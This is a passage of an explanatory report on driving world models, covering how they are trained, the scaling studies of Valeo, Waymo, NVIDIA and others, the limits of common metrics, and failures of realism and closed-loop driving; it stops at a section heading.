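# Driving world models: which failures will last, and whether scaling will remove them

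## What driving world models do and how they go wrong

A driving world model is a learned simulator that generates what a car's sensors would then show, given what they have shown so far and what the car does next. Companies and university groups build these models because the events that matter most for safety are rare on public roads, and staging them there would endanger people. The ego vehicle is the car whose sensors and actions the model represents. A separate system, the driving policy, decides how the ego vehicle moves. A rollout is one simulated continuation that the model builds step by step, and a single starting scene can lead to many rollouts.

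The idea of a world model is older than its use in cars. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces it to an early control system of Schmidhuber's, in which an extra module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. The paper defines a world model as one that assigns probabilities to the next state of the environment, the next observation and the next reward, given the present state and an action. A car's sensors never capture the whole state of a street. They can miss a person standing behind a parked van, for example, so a driving model has to infer the state from recent sensor readings.

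### What goes in and what comes out

*X-World* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, describes a typical driving world model. The model takes in a short history of video from seven cameras around the car and the actions the car is about to perform, expressed as velocity, curvature, roll and pitch. It generates the video those cameras would record if the car carried out those actions. Users can also supply the positions of other road users, the lane lines and road edges, and a text prompt for weather or time of day. These extra inputs make a scene repeatable, so users can test two driving policies under the same conditions. The model can also run without any camera history, but XPeng's team does not count that mode as a world model because nothing ties the output to a present state.

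Other developers supply much the same information in different ways. *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025), from the British company Wayve, uses speed and curvature, three-dimensional boxes around other road users, each camera's geometry, and labels for such things as country, speed limit and traffic-light state. Wayve hid some of the box information at random during training, so the model learned to fill in whatever a user leaves out. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) turns the planned path into a picture. Simulation software draws lanes, signs and boxes as each camera would see them from the car's new position, and the model generates photorealistic frames that match the drawing. The simulator that Waymo (2026) announced produces lidar, the distance readings of a laser scanner, as well as camera images.

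In OmniDreams, the paths of other road users usually come from a recording or from separate traffic software, not from the video model. kashyap7x, in *World Modeling for Physical AI*, finds the same division in the simulators of NVIDIA, Wayve and Waymo, where a traffic generator lays out the scene and its behaviour and a video generator renders it. If a simulated car cuts in as no human driver would, the fault may therefore lie in the traffic generator, even when every frame looks perfect.

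Generative models compete with an older method, reconstruction, in which software rebuilds a recorded street in three dimensions and lets the policy drive through the copy. A reconstruction is faithful near the recorded path, but typically only within a few metres to either side. Further out, the images blur, ghost or go missing. A generative model can depict places and events that nobody recorded, so there is often no recording to check its output against.

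### How developers train them

Training starts with compression, because raw video holds far too many pixels to predict one by one. Hu, Russell and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA-1*, reduced each frame to 576 tokens, each one an entry in a learned vocabulary of 8,192. They then trained a network on 4,700 hours of London driving to predict the next token from all the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next piece of text. The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is

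L = −Σ log p(zᵢ | z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁, c)

where zᵢ is the i-th image token and c stands for the accompanying text and the car's past actions. The loss is small when the network gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. To generate video, the program draws a token from the predicted probabilities, appends it and repeats, and a second network turns the finished tokens into smooth footage. How it draws matters a good deal. When Hu and colleagues always took the likeliest token, the video got stuck in a repetitive loop. When they drew from the full range of tokens, improbable ones threw the model off course. They settled on drawing from a short list of the likeliest.

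Flow matching works on a block of frames at once and starts from noise. Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, give the recipe they used at the car-parts supplier Valeo. Take a compressed real clip x₁ and a block of random noise x₀ of the same shape, and mix them in proportion t, so that xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁. Then train a network u to output the direction that leads from the noise to the clip:

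L = E ‖u(xₜ, t, c) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

E is the average over clips, noise and values of t, and c is the information the network may use, such as the first frame and the planned path. To generate a clip, the program starts with pure noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps until t reaches 1. GAIA-2 also uses this method. Russell and colleagues replaced GAIA-1's discrete tokens with continuous values and report that this made motion smoother.

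Both losses reward resemblance to recorded video, and neither contains a term for safety. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026) points out that when a loss weights every part of the image equally, background and general appearance dominate it, even though the change that determines whether there is an accident may occupy a small patch of the frame.

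A next-token model is trained to continue recordings of real driving, but in a long simulation, more and more of what it continues is its own output. Errors in that output carry over into later frames, and the scene can become less and less plausible or consistent, which is called drift.

Wayve's GAIA-1 appeared in September 2023, followed by Vista in 2024 and GAIA-2 in March 2025. Vista is an open model that later researchers often use as a baseline. Company simulators then came in quick succession. Wayve launched GAIA-3 in December 2025, according to James's *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (2025). The Waymo World Model followed in February 2026, X-World in March and OmniDreams in June. XPeng had upgraded X-World by 24 November, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Upgrades X-World With Virtual City and Real-Time Simulation* (2026).

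### Three uses

One use is to make training data. A developer with no footage of a flooded street or a loose elephant, both among Waymo's examples, can generate some and add it to the training data for the driving policy or the object-recognition software. NVIDIA's researchers cite earlier work, Cosmos-Drive-Dreams, in which synthetic clips improved both driving policies and object recognition.

World models also serve as test tracks. Here the distinction between open loop and closed loop becomes important. In open loop, a tester scores the policy against a recording, for instance by comparing its planned path with the one the human driver took, and nothing the policy decides alters the next frame. In closed loop, the policy's actions change what it sees next. With OmniDreams, one turn of the loop goes like this:

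1. The policy receives camera frames and plans a path.
2. The simulation software moves the ego vehicle and the surrounding traffic, then draws the scene from the new positions.
3. OmniDreams generates the next short chunk of video to match the drawing.
4. The policy receives those frames and plans again.

In NVIDIA's comparison of simulators, each chunk covered 533 milliseconds. The car and the traffic had to stay on their chosen paths until the chunk ended, so a policy could not start braking partway through. Developers can use the same loop to train a policy by trial and error, which XPeng names as a main purpose of X-World.

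The remaining use is to predict outcomes before the car acts. The Wisconsin researchers take several candidate paths, generate a 25-frame clip for each from the same current camera image, score the clips, and choose the path with the highest score. The score is a safety factor multiplied by a weighted average of progress, comfort and the time margin to other road users, so a predicted collision lowers the score even if the ride is smooth.

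Predictions of this kind resemble counterfactuals, but a strict counterfactual is about what would have happened in one particular recorded episode if the car had acted differently. Waymo gives the example of asking whether a car that yielded could have gone ahead safely. The recording isn't enough to tell, because it shows how the other drivers responded to a car that waited.

### World-model faults, policy faults and crashes

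World-model faults, driving-policy faults and crashes are three different things. A fault in the world model is a wrong prediction, such as a truck that dissolves in the middle of a junction. A fault in the driving policy is a bad decision given what the policy could see. A crash on the road is a physical event that can happen without either fault, as when another driver runs into a stationary car. A crash inside the simulator is not evidence of a world-model fault, because a faithful simulator should show a collision if the policy's bad driving would cause one.

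A fault in a world model can still lead to a crash, either by misleading a car that consults the model before acting or by misleading a developer who uses it for testing. In the first case, the Wisconsin researchers argue that if the model cannot generate a collision, a dangerous path may look as safe as a cautious one, and the policy may take it. In testing, a pedestrian might fade out of the simulated video just as a careless policy reaches the crossing. The policy would then pass the test, and the developer could release it onto roads where it may hit someone. The opposite mistake is less dangerous but wastes effort. If the model turns a red light green, the policy drives on, and the test log shows a violation even though the policy's cameras showed a green light. NVIDIA's researchers warn that errors in traffic lights, lane markings and road structure inevitably carry over into the policy's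 behaviour.

A tester can tell the two kinds of fault apart by changing one component and keeping the rest fixed. NVIDIA's team ran the same policies through the same scenes twice, once with OmniDreams and once with a reconstruction-based simulator, and kept the traffic software, physics and starting positions the same. Any difference in incidents therefore came from the images. The comparison shows only that the two simulators differ, and a tester needs an outside reference to tell which one is wrong.

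This bookkeeping matters most for a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A thousand simulated miles without a collision support that argument only to the extent that the simulator would have shown a collision if one would have happened on a real road.

### Three classes of failure

Failures of scenario realism are scenes, objects or movements that could not occur, or that look wrong. When NVIDIA's researchers edited an unusual object into the first frame and had OmniDreams continue from it, the result often contained visual artifacts and inconsistent motion, because the accompanying drawing had no box for the object. Odd obstacles belong to the long tail, the many kinds of event that are each rare but together make up much of the remaining risk. The researchers reduced the problem by training a variant with boxes removed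 at random, so the model had to infer from the images where things were and how they moved.

Temporal consistency fails when each frame is passable but the frames are inconsistent with one another. Besnier and colleagues show five-second clips of the same hard scene from models of different sizes. Those with fewer than 20 million parameters (a network's adjustable numbers) got the general layout right but quickly lost track of objects. A model with 1.1 billion parameters looked much better but still broke down after about 2.5 seconds, the length of the clips it trained on. Only their largest model, with 9 billion, stayed coherent to the end. This is one scene, so it illustrates the failure but is weak evidence of a trend with model size.

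Interactive safety concerns what happens when road users come into conflict. The Wisconsin researchers gave Vista and another open model, GEM, dashcam footage from just before real collisions, and the models often generated futures without a collision. The researchers attribute this to survivorship bias, a tilt towards safe endings that a model learns from driving logs in which dangerous moments almost always ended safely. Besides lacking examples of crashes, the model learns from the risky encounters in the logs that such encounters turn out well.

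A flaw can belong to more than one class. A cyclist vanishing for half a second is a consistency failure, and it is also a safety failure if the cyclist was beside the ego vehicle. The three classes are still worth separating because they need different measurements, and the usual metrics cover some classes better than others.

### What the usual metrics measure

Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of features that an image-recognition network extracts from generated and real frames. A lower value means a closer match. Fréchet video distance (FVD) does the same with a network that processes whole clips, so it also registers unnatural motion. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between two paths at matching moments. Besnier and colleagues use it to test whether the simulated car went where it should, by comparing the ego vehicle's path in a real clip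 with the path that software recovers from the generated clip.

FID and FVD describe collections of clips, and their values depend on the network that extracts the features. Besnier and colleagues computed FVD with two such networks for their two largest models, before adding control by a planned path, and got opposite rankings. The 1.1-billion-parameter model scored better with one network (33.9 against 37.2), and the 9-billion-parameter model scored better with the other (75.9 against 89.5). Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the set-ups match.

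None of the three metrics measures whether a collision occurs when it should. A clip in which the oncoming car disappears can still have sharp frames, smooth motion and an accurate ego path. Zeng and Dong (2026) argue more generally in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* that better visual fidelity or open-loop accuracy does not necessarily make closed-loop driving safer.

### Scaling, scaling laws and the loss floor

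Scaling means increasing model size, training data or training compute while keeping the method the same. A scaling law is a curve, fitted to a series of training runs, that relates the loss to one of those quantities. Besnier and colleagues use the common form

L(x) = L₀ + A·x^(−a)

where x is the quantity that grows (in their case the number of parameters, the number of clips seen in training, or the compute spent) and L(x) is the loss on driving video kept out of training. A sets the size of the part of the loss that scaling can remove, and the exponent a sets how fast that part shrinks. L₀ is the loss floor, which the curve approaches but never passes.

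The exponent a determines how much x must grow to halve the removable part. The factor is 2^(1/a), which is 4 if a is 0.5 and 16 if a is 0.25, and each further halving requires the same factor again. Developers can fit such curves on small models to estimate what a large one should achieve. Hu and colleagues did this for GAIA-1 in 2023, using models 10 to 10,000 times smaller, and predicted the full model's final loss with high accuracy.

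The floor, L₀, is an estimate, since no run ever reaches it. Its value depends on what is held fixed. In the Valeo fits, a model of a given size approaches its own floor as training continues, and a larger model has a lower floor. A different training method or mix of footage would also give a new curve with a new L₀.

A scaling law also predicts only the loss it was fitted to, which for these models is an average over ordinary recorded driving. Nearly all dangerous encounters in the recordings end safely, so a model could reach the lowest loss the law allows and still generate a safe ending for every such encounter. A low loss therefore doesn't show that the model simulates these encounters faithfully, and more footage of the same kind would not change that.

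## What more data and compute have been measured to improve

Scaling studies of driving measure different things. Valeo's study measures how well a model generates driving video, so it is direct evidence about world models. Waymo's measures how well a model predicts the movements of road users, without generating images. Most of the others train driving policies, so a better score means that the car makes better decisions. It does not show whether any simulator has become more faithful.

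### Eleven model sizes, one body of footage

Besnier and colleagues published the Valeo study in August 2026. Their roughly 5,500 hours of footage from 28 countries came from the company NATIX. They kept only the front-camera video and cut it into 2.5-second clips, about 6.3 million of them distinct, for training. Each model takes the first frame of a clip as input and generates the rest.

The researchers trained models of eleven sizes, from 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters, in more than 200 runs. At each size they tried several learning rates (how far each training step moves the parameters) and batch sizes (how many clips each step averages over), then kept the best result. Without that search, a poor setting could make a model perform worse than its size allows.

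For the first fit they held training exposure fixed at 10 million clips. Exposure counts every clip the model sees, repeats included. The result was

L(N) = 0.0595 + 0.1041·N^(−0.2125)

The paper defines N only as the number of parameters, but the formula reproduces the measured losses only if N is in millions. For the largest model, N is 1,143 and the formula gives the measured loss of 0.0828. The smallest model had a loss of 0.1528. Across all eleven sizes, the formula was off by about 0.6% on average. The losses showed no sign of levelling off, but halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 26 times as many parameters.

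The second fit follows each model as it trains for longer. The exponent averages 0.74, so about two and a half times the exposure halves the removable part of the loss. But little of that part is left after 10 million clips, when the 1.1-billion-parameter model was only about 0.005 above its own floor of 0.078. According to the fitted curves, showing it eight times as many clips would lower the loss by about 0.004, while making the model eight times larger would lower it by about 0.008 for roughly the same compute. Longer training is therefore the quickest way to improve a model of fixed size, but a developer with a growing budget does better to enlarge the model.

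### What a given amount of compute buys

The third fit takes the best combination of model size and exposure at each level of compute:

L(C) = 0.0522 + 0.5955·C^(−0.1544)

C is training compute in trillions of arithmetic operations. Besnier and colleagues used this curve to plan a model with 9 billion parameters. Training it on 10 million clips would require a C of about 1.4 billion, and they predicted a loss of 0.0753.

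Of that 0.0753, the floor accounts for 0.0522, and scaling could still remove the other 0.0231. Doubling compute removes about a tenth of this removable part, which lowers the total loss by about 3%. Halving the removable part would take about 89 times as much compute (2^(1/0.1544)) and lower the total loss by 15%, to about 0.064. Halving it again would take another factor of 89, or nearly 8,000 times the original compute.

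The lowest loss in the study is 0.0781, far above the fitted floor. A somewhat different floor would also fit if the exponent changed with it, and these numbers would then change. Besnier and colleagues advise caution about the floor because their dataset is finite.

### Testing the prediction at 9 billion parameters

The 9-billion-parameter model was eight times larger than any model used to fit the curve. After training on 12 million clips, it reached a loss of 0.0781, the lowest in the study but higher than the 0.0753 the curve predicted.

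Besnier and colleagues put the forecast's error at 3.6%. That figure is correct, but it makes the forecast look more accurate than it was, because more than two thirds of the predicted loss is a floor that scaling was not expected to lower. The miss of 0.0028 is about 12% of the remaining 0.0231. The forecast was right that a much larger model would improve, and roughly right about how much, but the fitted curve reaches the run's actual loss of 0.0781 with a little under half the planned compute.

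The researchers think the learning rate is the likely cause. Training became unstable at this size, so they cut the rate to a tenth of its value after 3.2 million clips. The smaller models had kept a constant rate after a warm-up, and the curve assumes that all the models are trained the same way. This explanation is plausible, but a single run can't show whether the learning rate was poor or the curve flattens at large sizes. Models of 3 or 4 billion parameters would help settle the question, and the researchers name the lack of them as their main limitation.

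One of the paper's supporting arguments is weaker than it looks because it compares two different quantities. The researchers predicted 0.0753 for a run of about 10 million clips. A curve fitted afterwards to the 9-billion-parameter run has a floor of 0.0748, which is the level that endless training would approach. The researchers take the closeness of the two numbers as independent confirmation, but by the later curve, the model would need around 160 million clips to reach 0.0753.

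Valeo also used the same existing video compressor, unchanged, for all the models, so the fits can't show how much a better compressor would lower the floor.

### Sharper video, but hardly better steering

Developers care about the loss only because it is supposed to be a proxy for usefulness. Besnier and colleagues further trained their two largest models to follow a planned path, then compared 2.5-second videos from both on 2,000 test clips. They balanced the clips across eleven kinds of manoeuvre so that driving straight would not dominate. Lower scores are better on every line.

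| Measure | 1.1 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID, Inception network | 4.41 | 4.03 | −9% |
| FID, DINOv2 network | 63.9 | 42.2 | −34% |
| FVD, I3D network | 32.9 | 24.7 | −25% |
| FVD, VideoMAE network | 49.3 | 45.0 | −9% |
| Error in following the path (ADE) | 3.92 m | 3.84 m | −2% |

The video scores all improve, including FVD with the I3D network, on which the larger model had been behind before the path training.

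The larger model, with 9 billion parameters, gained little in path-following. Before the extra training, neither model received a path, so each had to predict where the car would go, and the errors were 4.90 m and 4.02 m. Supplying the path cut the smaller model's error by 0.98 m but the larger model's by only 0.18 m. The larger model therefore followed a given path only slightly more accurately than it had predicted one, which is a serious weakness in a closed-loop simulator.

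The problem may come more from the method than from the model's size. In the larger model, the signal for how much noise the video contained overwhelmed the signal for the path, so the researchers had to train the path input separately before training everything together. A different way of feeding in the path might work better at the same size.

Measurement error also limits what we can conclude from the table. No exact record of the cars' paths existed, so software called OccAny estimated them from the video, both for training and for scoring. On a different dataset, its estimates were off by 0.90 m on average. Some of that error may cancel when OccAny processes both the real clip and the generated one, but a difference of 0.08 m is too small to show that either model steers better.

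To compare their two models with earlier work, Besnier and colleagues trained both further on nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Both beat the published FID and FVD scores of earlier open models. The 9-billion-parameter model had an FID of 2.72, against 6.9 for Vista, but one of its FVD scores was slightly worse than the smaller model's, at 32.6 against 30.7. The researchers again suspect the learning rate, which they had set ten times lower for most of the larger model. Training details can apparently hide the benefit of size at this scale.

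### A hundredth of the footage

Driving video is expensive to collect and privacy law restricts its use, so it matters whether a model can learn from repeated footage instead of new footage. Besnier and colleagues trained their 135-million-parameter model on 12.5 million clips per run, counting repeats, and drew the clips from smaller and smaller pools. With the full 5,500 hours, each clip appeared about twice and the loss was 0.0939. With 55 hours, each clip appeared about 200 times and the loss was 0.0980. The loss rose sharply only with 5.5 hours, when each clip appeared close to 2,000 times.

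The researchers hypothesise that repetition does so little harm because flow matching mixes a clip with fresh noise, in a different proportion, each time it is used. The model never trains on exactly the same example twice, so it is harder to memorise the correct output.

Besnier and colleagues describe the loss as nearly flat between 55 and 5,500 hours of footage. Cutting the footage a hundredfold raised the loss by only 0.0041, but that is almost as large as the 0.0047 improvement from increasing the model from 1.1 billion to 9 billion parameters. The test also used a fairly small model, and they expect new footage to matter again for larger models, which will need more passes over the same clips.

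A 55-hour pool would also typically contain about a hundredth of the long-tail events in the full collection, and missing the rest would barely change the average loss.

### Waymo's models of how road users move

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used far more data, with 447,000 hours of human driving. Its model receives five seconds of history, consisting of the tracked positions of road users, the road layout and the traffic lights. It then predicts the next eleven seconds of movement for eight road users together, one small displacement at a time, much as GAIA-1 predicts image tokens. Because the model predicts their movements jointly, the Waymo team describes it as a simple form of world modelling. It resembles the traffic generator inside a simulator, and its results don't measure image quality.

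The team trained 84 models, from 900,000 to 118 million parameters, at seven levels of compute. At each level they trained smaller models for longer, so that every run used the same amount of compute, and looked for the size with the lowest loss. The best number of parameters grew as C^0.63 and the best number of training examples as C^0.44, where C is compute. With ten times the compute, the best model would be about 4.3 times larger and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples.

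At equal compute, the best motion model was also about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because most driving logs show routine driving, so a model needs many examples to see enough of the less common manoeuvres. If so, driving requires more data relative to model size than language does, which is a difficulty for an industry that has to collect its data by car.

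Some of that data might come cheaply from observing other drivers. A model trained without the ego vehicle's movements still learned to predict them from everyone else's. Ten miles of observed driving were as useful as two to three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's own drivers. All the observations came from Waymo's cars, though, so they may resemble the ego vehicle's driving more than footage from elsewhere would.

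The loss fell with compute, but less steeply at the high end than a pure power law would allow, and adding a constant made the fit much better. The obvious reading of that constant is that road users are partly unpredictable, and that the models are getting close to the limit. Baniodeh and colleagues offer it as one possibility, but their leading explanations concern the experiment itself:

- The dataset, although huge, is limited, and the models may have passed over the same examples more than once.
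- The examples overlap, because the team cut a new one every 1.5 seconds from the same 30-second recordings.
- The models receive only a basic description of the scene. A pedestrian's glance over the shoulder, for instance, would be missing from a record of positions and speeds.

The last two are faults that a developer could fix without making anything larger. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, so its constant isn't necessarily a limit on how well any model can predict traffic.

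### Closed-loop failures at Waymo

Baniodeh and colleagues then turned their predictors into driving policies by training each one briefly to plan only for the ego vehicle along a given route. They tested the policies in 30-second simulations in which some road users replayed their recorded movements and others, controlled by a learned model, reacted. At each step, the policy generated 128 possible plans and chose one, favoring plans that were close to the others and made progress. The simulator carried out the first tenth of a second of that plan before the policy planned again.

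The number of failed simulations fell as pretraining compute grew, again following a power law plus a constant. This is encouraging, because closed-loop driving performance is much closer to what a developer wants than a lower loss is. But the curve combines three kinds of failure. A simulation fails if the policy causes a collision, or if it gets significantly further or significantly less far along the route than the human driver did. A policy that only learned to match human pace would improve its score without becoming any safer, so the curve can't be read as a collision rate.

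The team also tuned every policy to be about equally assertive, by balancing the cases of too much and too little progress. Otherwise a less assertive model might have looked safer for reasons unrelated to size. They caution that their range of compute, a little over two orders of magnitude, is too narrow to establish that failures or distance errors follow a power law.

### Driving policies that learn from more data

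Studies at other companies find less agreement between open-loop and closed-loop results. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained an end-to-end policy, a single network that turns camera images into a planned path, on 16 to 8,192 hours of human driving. They measured how far its planned position after three seconds was from the human driver's. With 8,192 hours, the error was 0.912 m. They estimated that a further 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% about 29,000, and 5% about 273,000.

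The amount of data needed rises so fast because the fitted curve levels off only about 7% below the error already reached, so a 5% improvement would be most of the reduction still possible. Even these estimates may be too optimistic. A curve fitted to runs of up to 2,048 hours predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error that actually took 8,192.

However, that floor applies to one small network. With a larger image-processing component, the policy matched the old error using about 3,000 hours of data, 63% less than before. The apparent shortage of data was therefore partly due to the network's small size.

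In closed loop, the gains stopped much earlier. Naumann and colleagues tested their policies in a simulator on two stretches of highway with little traffic and measured how far the car drove before leaving the drivable area. The distance grew with training data up to 256 hours, then stayed at around 1 km. A larger planning component didn't increase it further, and neither did altering the training images to narrow the gap between real and simulated scenes. The researchers attributed the plateau partly to small steering errors, which carry the car into positions that careful human drivers rarely get into. The logs therefore contain few examples of how to recover, and more logs of the same careful driving add few.

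*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar split at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. The study used up to 4 million demonstrations, or about 30,000 hours. Open-loop error followed a power law with an exponent of 0.188, so doubling the data cut the error by about 12%. In closed loop, the scores for navigation and efficiency kept rising with more data. The scores for safety and comfort rose quickly at first, but the gains slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the open-loop and closed-loop tests did not use matching scenes, which may explain part of the difference.

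They also changed the mix of data while keeping the total amount fixed. For two types of scene that the policy handled badly, they doubled the number of examples, and error in those scenes fell by 9.7% to 16.9%. Adding a few hundred or a few thousand well-chosen demonstrations thus reduced error in those scenes about as much as doubling the entire dataset did in the average scene.

### Plateaus that depend on the method

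A plateau under one method may not occur under another. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) compares policies in CARLA, a driving simulator with computer-generated scenes. Some of the policies output a single path. When human drivers in the same situation sometimes pass an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, such a policy can output a path between the two. Other policies use diffusion, which is related to flow matching, to sample one path from the range a human might take. The diffusion policies improved more with additional data.

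The same researchers achieved a large improvement without extra data by reducing the detail that reached the planner, from 10,000 small patches of the surroundings to 375 coarser ones. The policy then completed 57% of test routes successfully, up from 36%. The open-loop error only fell from 1.45 m to 1.43 m, so that measure alone would have shown almost none of the improvement. Holtz and colleagues think that the detailed version had learned to react to irrelevant landmarks, which does little harm on average but causes severe failures in particular places.

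World modelling can itself be the change of method that improves a driving policy. *DriveVLA-W0* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2025) trained policies to predict images as well as the driver's actions. Its premise was that a few numbers for steering and speed give a large network too little to learn from. The policies predict images only during training, not while driving. With 70 million frames of training data, adding image prediction cut path error by 28.8% and collision rates by 19.7% in one design, and by 3.7% and 15.9% in another. With 700,000 frames the results were mixed, and in one design collisions rose by 11%.

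The test set had only 100 scenarios, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The experiment also measured only the policy, not the accuracy of the predicted images. It therefore supports the claim that learning to predict a scene helps a network drive, but doesn't show that the network would be a trustworthy simulator.

A model can have a lower path error and still collide more often. In the same paper, Li and colleagues trained an older design, TransFuser, in two sizes, with 50 million and 7 billion parameters. On the full 70 million frames, the larger version had a slightly lower path error but a collision rate about 14% higher.

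### What policies learn about other cars

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied what had improved inside driving policies by training simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict the future positions of nearby vehicles from a policy's internal activity. If a probe can predict these positions when the raw inputs alone are not enough, the policy has computed something about where those vehicles are going.

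The closed-loop results of one policy trained to imitate recorded drivers leveled off after about 20,000 scenes. More data made the policy better at ignoring vehicles that would stay far away, but it still did not clearly distinguish nearby vehicles that were approaching from those that were moving away. Before simulated collisions, the signal for the nearby vehicle became strong only in the last second, too late to avoid a crash.

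A second policy, which learned by trial and error in simulation, collided far less often despite training on at most 10,000 scenes. When it did collide, the signal again came mainly in the last second, though this finding rests on few cases.

The probes divide the surroundings into squares 12.5 m across, so they may miss finer knowledge. But editing the internal predictions directly, either by correcting a mistaken one or by placing another vehicle in the car's path, changed the car's plan in 113 of 181 cases across three models. Late or wrong predictions therefore appear to be a cause of bad plans in these models, and more driving data had only partly corrected them.

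### What a fall in average loss implies

A lower loss on held-out video means the model has become better, on average, at predicting footage like its training data. The loss is a useful sign of progress as long as the model and training recipe stay the same, but it is a poor guide to which of two different models predicts events correctly.

The clearest demonstration comes from outside driving. In *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained video models on a Rubik's cube with two squares along each edge. Each model is given the solved cube and a list of nine turns, and generates a video of the turns. Only three of the six faces are visible, so the model has to keep track of stickers that go out of sight and come back. A driving model has a similar task when a cyclist passes behind a bus. The models used flow matching and the same ready-made compressor as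 Valeo's, but here the researchers knew the right answer for every frame.

Loss fell along an approximate power law as the models and training data grew. After 1.5 million training videos, a model with 1 billion parameters had a lower loss than one with 70 million but was far worse at the task. The larger model generated recognisable cubes, but it got the colour of every visible sticker right after a turn in only 3.67% of cases, compared with 41.00% for the smaller model.

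This failing of large models was temporary. With more training, the 1-billion-parameter model reached 83.7%, well above the small one. Within any single model, lower loss generally went with more correct stickers. Scaling did teach these models to track what was not visible, but the loss was a poor indicator of when they had learned it.

Changing the training signal achieved a similar result with far less compute. Guo and colleagues had a model with 20 million parameters predict the sticker colours explicitly and use those predictions as it generated the video. Its accuracy rose from 31.1% to 67.3% on the same number of videos. A model with 550 million parameters needed about 30 times the compute to match that accuracy without the sticker-colour predictions. However, the sticker colours are a hand-made description of a toy world, and Guo and colleagues leave finding an equivalent for richer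 scenes to future research.

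## Realism of scenes, objects and physics

A generated street can look right and still be wrong, because the details that matter most for driving occupy very little of the picture. Take a frame of 800 by 448 pixels in which a pedestrian covers an area of 20 by 50. The pedestrian's share of the frame, f, is 0.28%. If the training loss averages the error over the whole frame, it equals

E = (1 − f)·E₁ + f·E₂

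where E₁ is the average error on the background and E₂ the average error on the pedestrian. When E₂ is ten times E₁, E is only 2.5% higher than if the two were equal, and slightly better asphalt and foliage would make up for that. The area where a tyre meets the road, or where two bumpers touch, is smaller still. Many models compute the loss on compressed features instead of pixels, but each feature stands for a patch of the frame, so the proportions hardly change.

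A motionless video can even score better than generated ones in pixel comparisons. *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten video models the first frame and a description of simulated household scenes in which objects slide, fall and collide. It compared their videos with the simulator's, and also scored a dummy video that repeated the first frame. The dummy beat all ten models on two standard measures of pixel similarity and on the average distance between the objects' positions and their correct positions. Most of each frame stays still in the simulator's videos too, and an object that moves the wrong way can end up further from its correct position than one that never moves.

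FVD avoids that problem. However, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* that it does not penalise a model for a physically implausible event.

### Six open models and 24 measures

*WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) scored six driving world models on 24 measures. These cover how the images look, whether software can rebuild a consistent three-dimensional scene from them, whether a driving policy can drive in the generated world, whether object-recognition software works there, and how people rate the output. All six are open research models from 2023 to 2025. They do not include the simulators of Wayve, Waymo and XPeng, so the results show what kinds of fault occur but not how common they are in the largest company systems.

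No model was best on every measure. DiST-4D had the best FVD, at 58 against 90 for OpenDWM, but OpenDWM's cars and pedestrians scored higher for realism with an image classifier. The classifier's average confidence in OpenDWM's objects was still only 36%, compared with an empirical maximum of 60%.

Liang and colleagues also ran recognition software, trained on real footage, on the generated videos. On detection (finding objects and placing them in three dimensions), DiST-4D scored 33.2%, about three quarters of the empirical maximum of 44.7%. On tracking (following the same car from frame to frame), it scored 15.3%, only about two fifths of the maximum of 36.3%. The generated cars were evidently easier to recognise than to follow. OpenDWM scored much lower, at 22.0% on detection and 6.9% on tracking. Liang and colleagues suspect that training OpenDWM on several datasets made its output less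 like the single dataset the recognition software was trained on. If so, some of its low score reflects a mismatch between datasets rather than unrealistic scenes.

Ten human annotators scored clips from 1 to 10 on realism, physical plausibility, consistency and the safety of the traffic's behaviour. In the results for four of the models, every average was low, between 2 and 3, although a few individual clips got an 8. The annotators saw each clip next to its depth map, object outlines and three-dimensional boxes, which probably helped them spot faults that a casual viewer would miss.

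### Good plans, short drives

The largest gap in WorldLens is between open-loop and closed-loop driving. These tests covered five models, of which only MagicDrive and DreamForge belong to the six above. The open-loop score takes the policy's planned path and simulates it for about four seconds while other road users replay their recorded movements:

score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC measures collision avoidance, DAC staying on the drivable area, EP progress, TTC the time margin to a collision, and C comfort. All five models scored between 71% and 79%.

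In closed loop, traffic software updates all vehicle positions every half second and draws their layout. The video model turns the layout and its own last three frames into new camera images, and the policy plans from those images. A run ends when the car hits something, leaves the drivable area, runs out of time or reaches its destination. Route completion, the distance driven divided by route length, ranged from 6.9% to 13.5%.

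*Is Your Driving World Model an All-Around Player?* (Kong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a shorter follow-up, reports that the best model completed 13.51% of routes. By the original paper's definition, the car covered 13.51% of the distance on average, so it may not have finished any route. The average comes from only five simulated sequences.

Part of the gap arises because one score covers four seconds and the other a whole route. MagicDrive's open-loop scores were 0.885 for avoiding collisions and 0.955 for staying on the road. If these are treated roughly as probabilities, MagicDrive has an 84.5% chance of getting through four seconds, and its average drive would last about 26 seconds. The same estimate for the best model, RLGF, is nearly two minutes, yet RLGF got only twice as far as MagicDrive. The estimate is crude, but it suggests that feedback adds further failures, as the policy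 reacts to flawed images and the video model generates new frames from its own flawed ones.

### How much of the failure belongs to the planners

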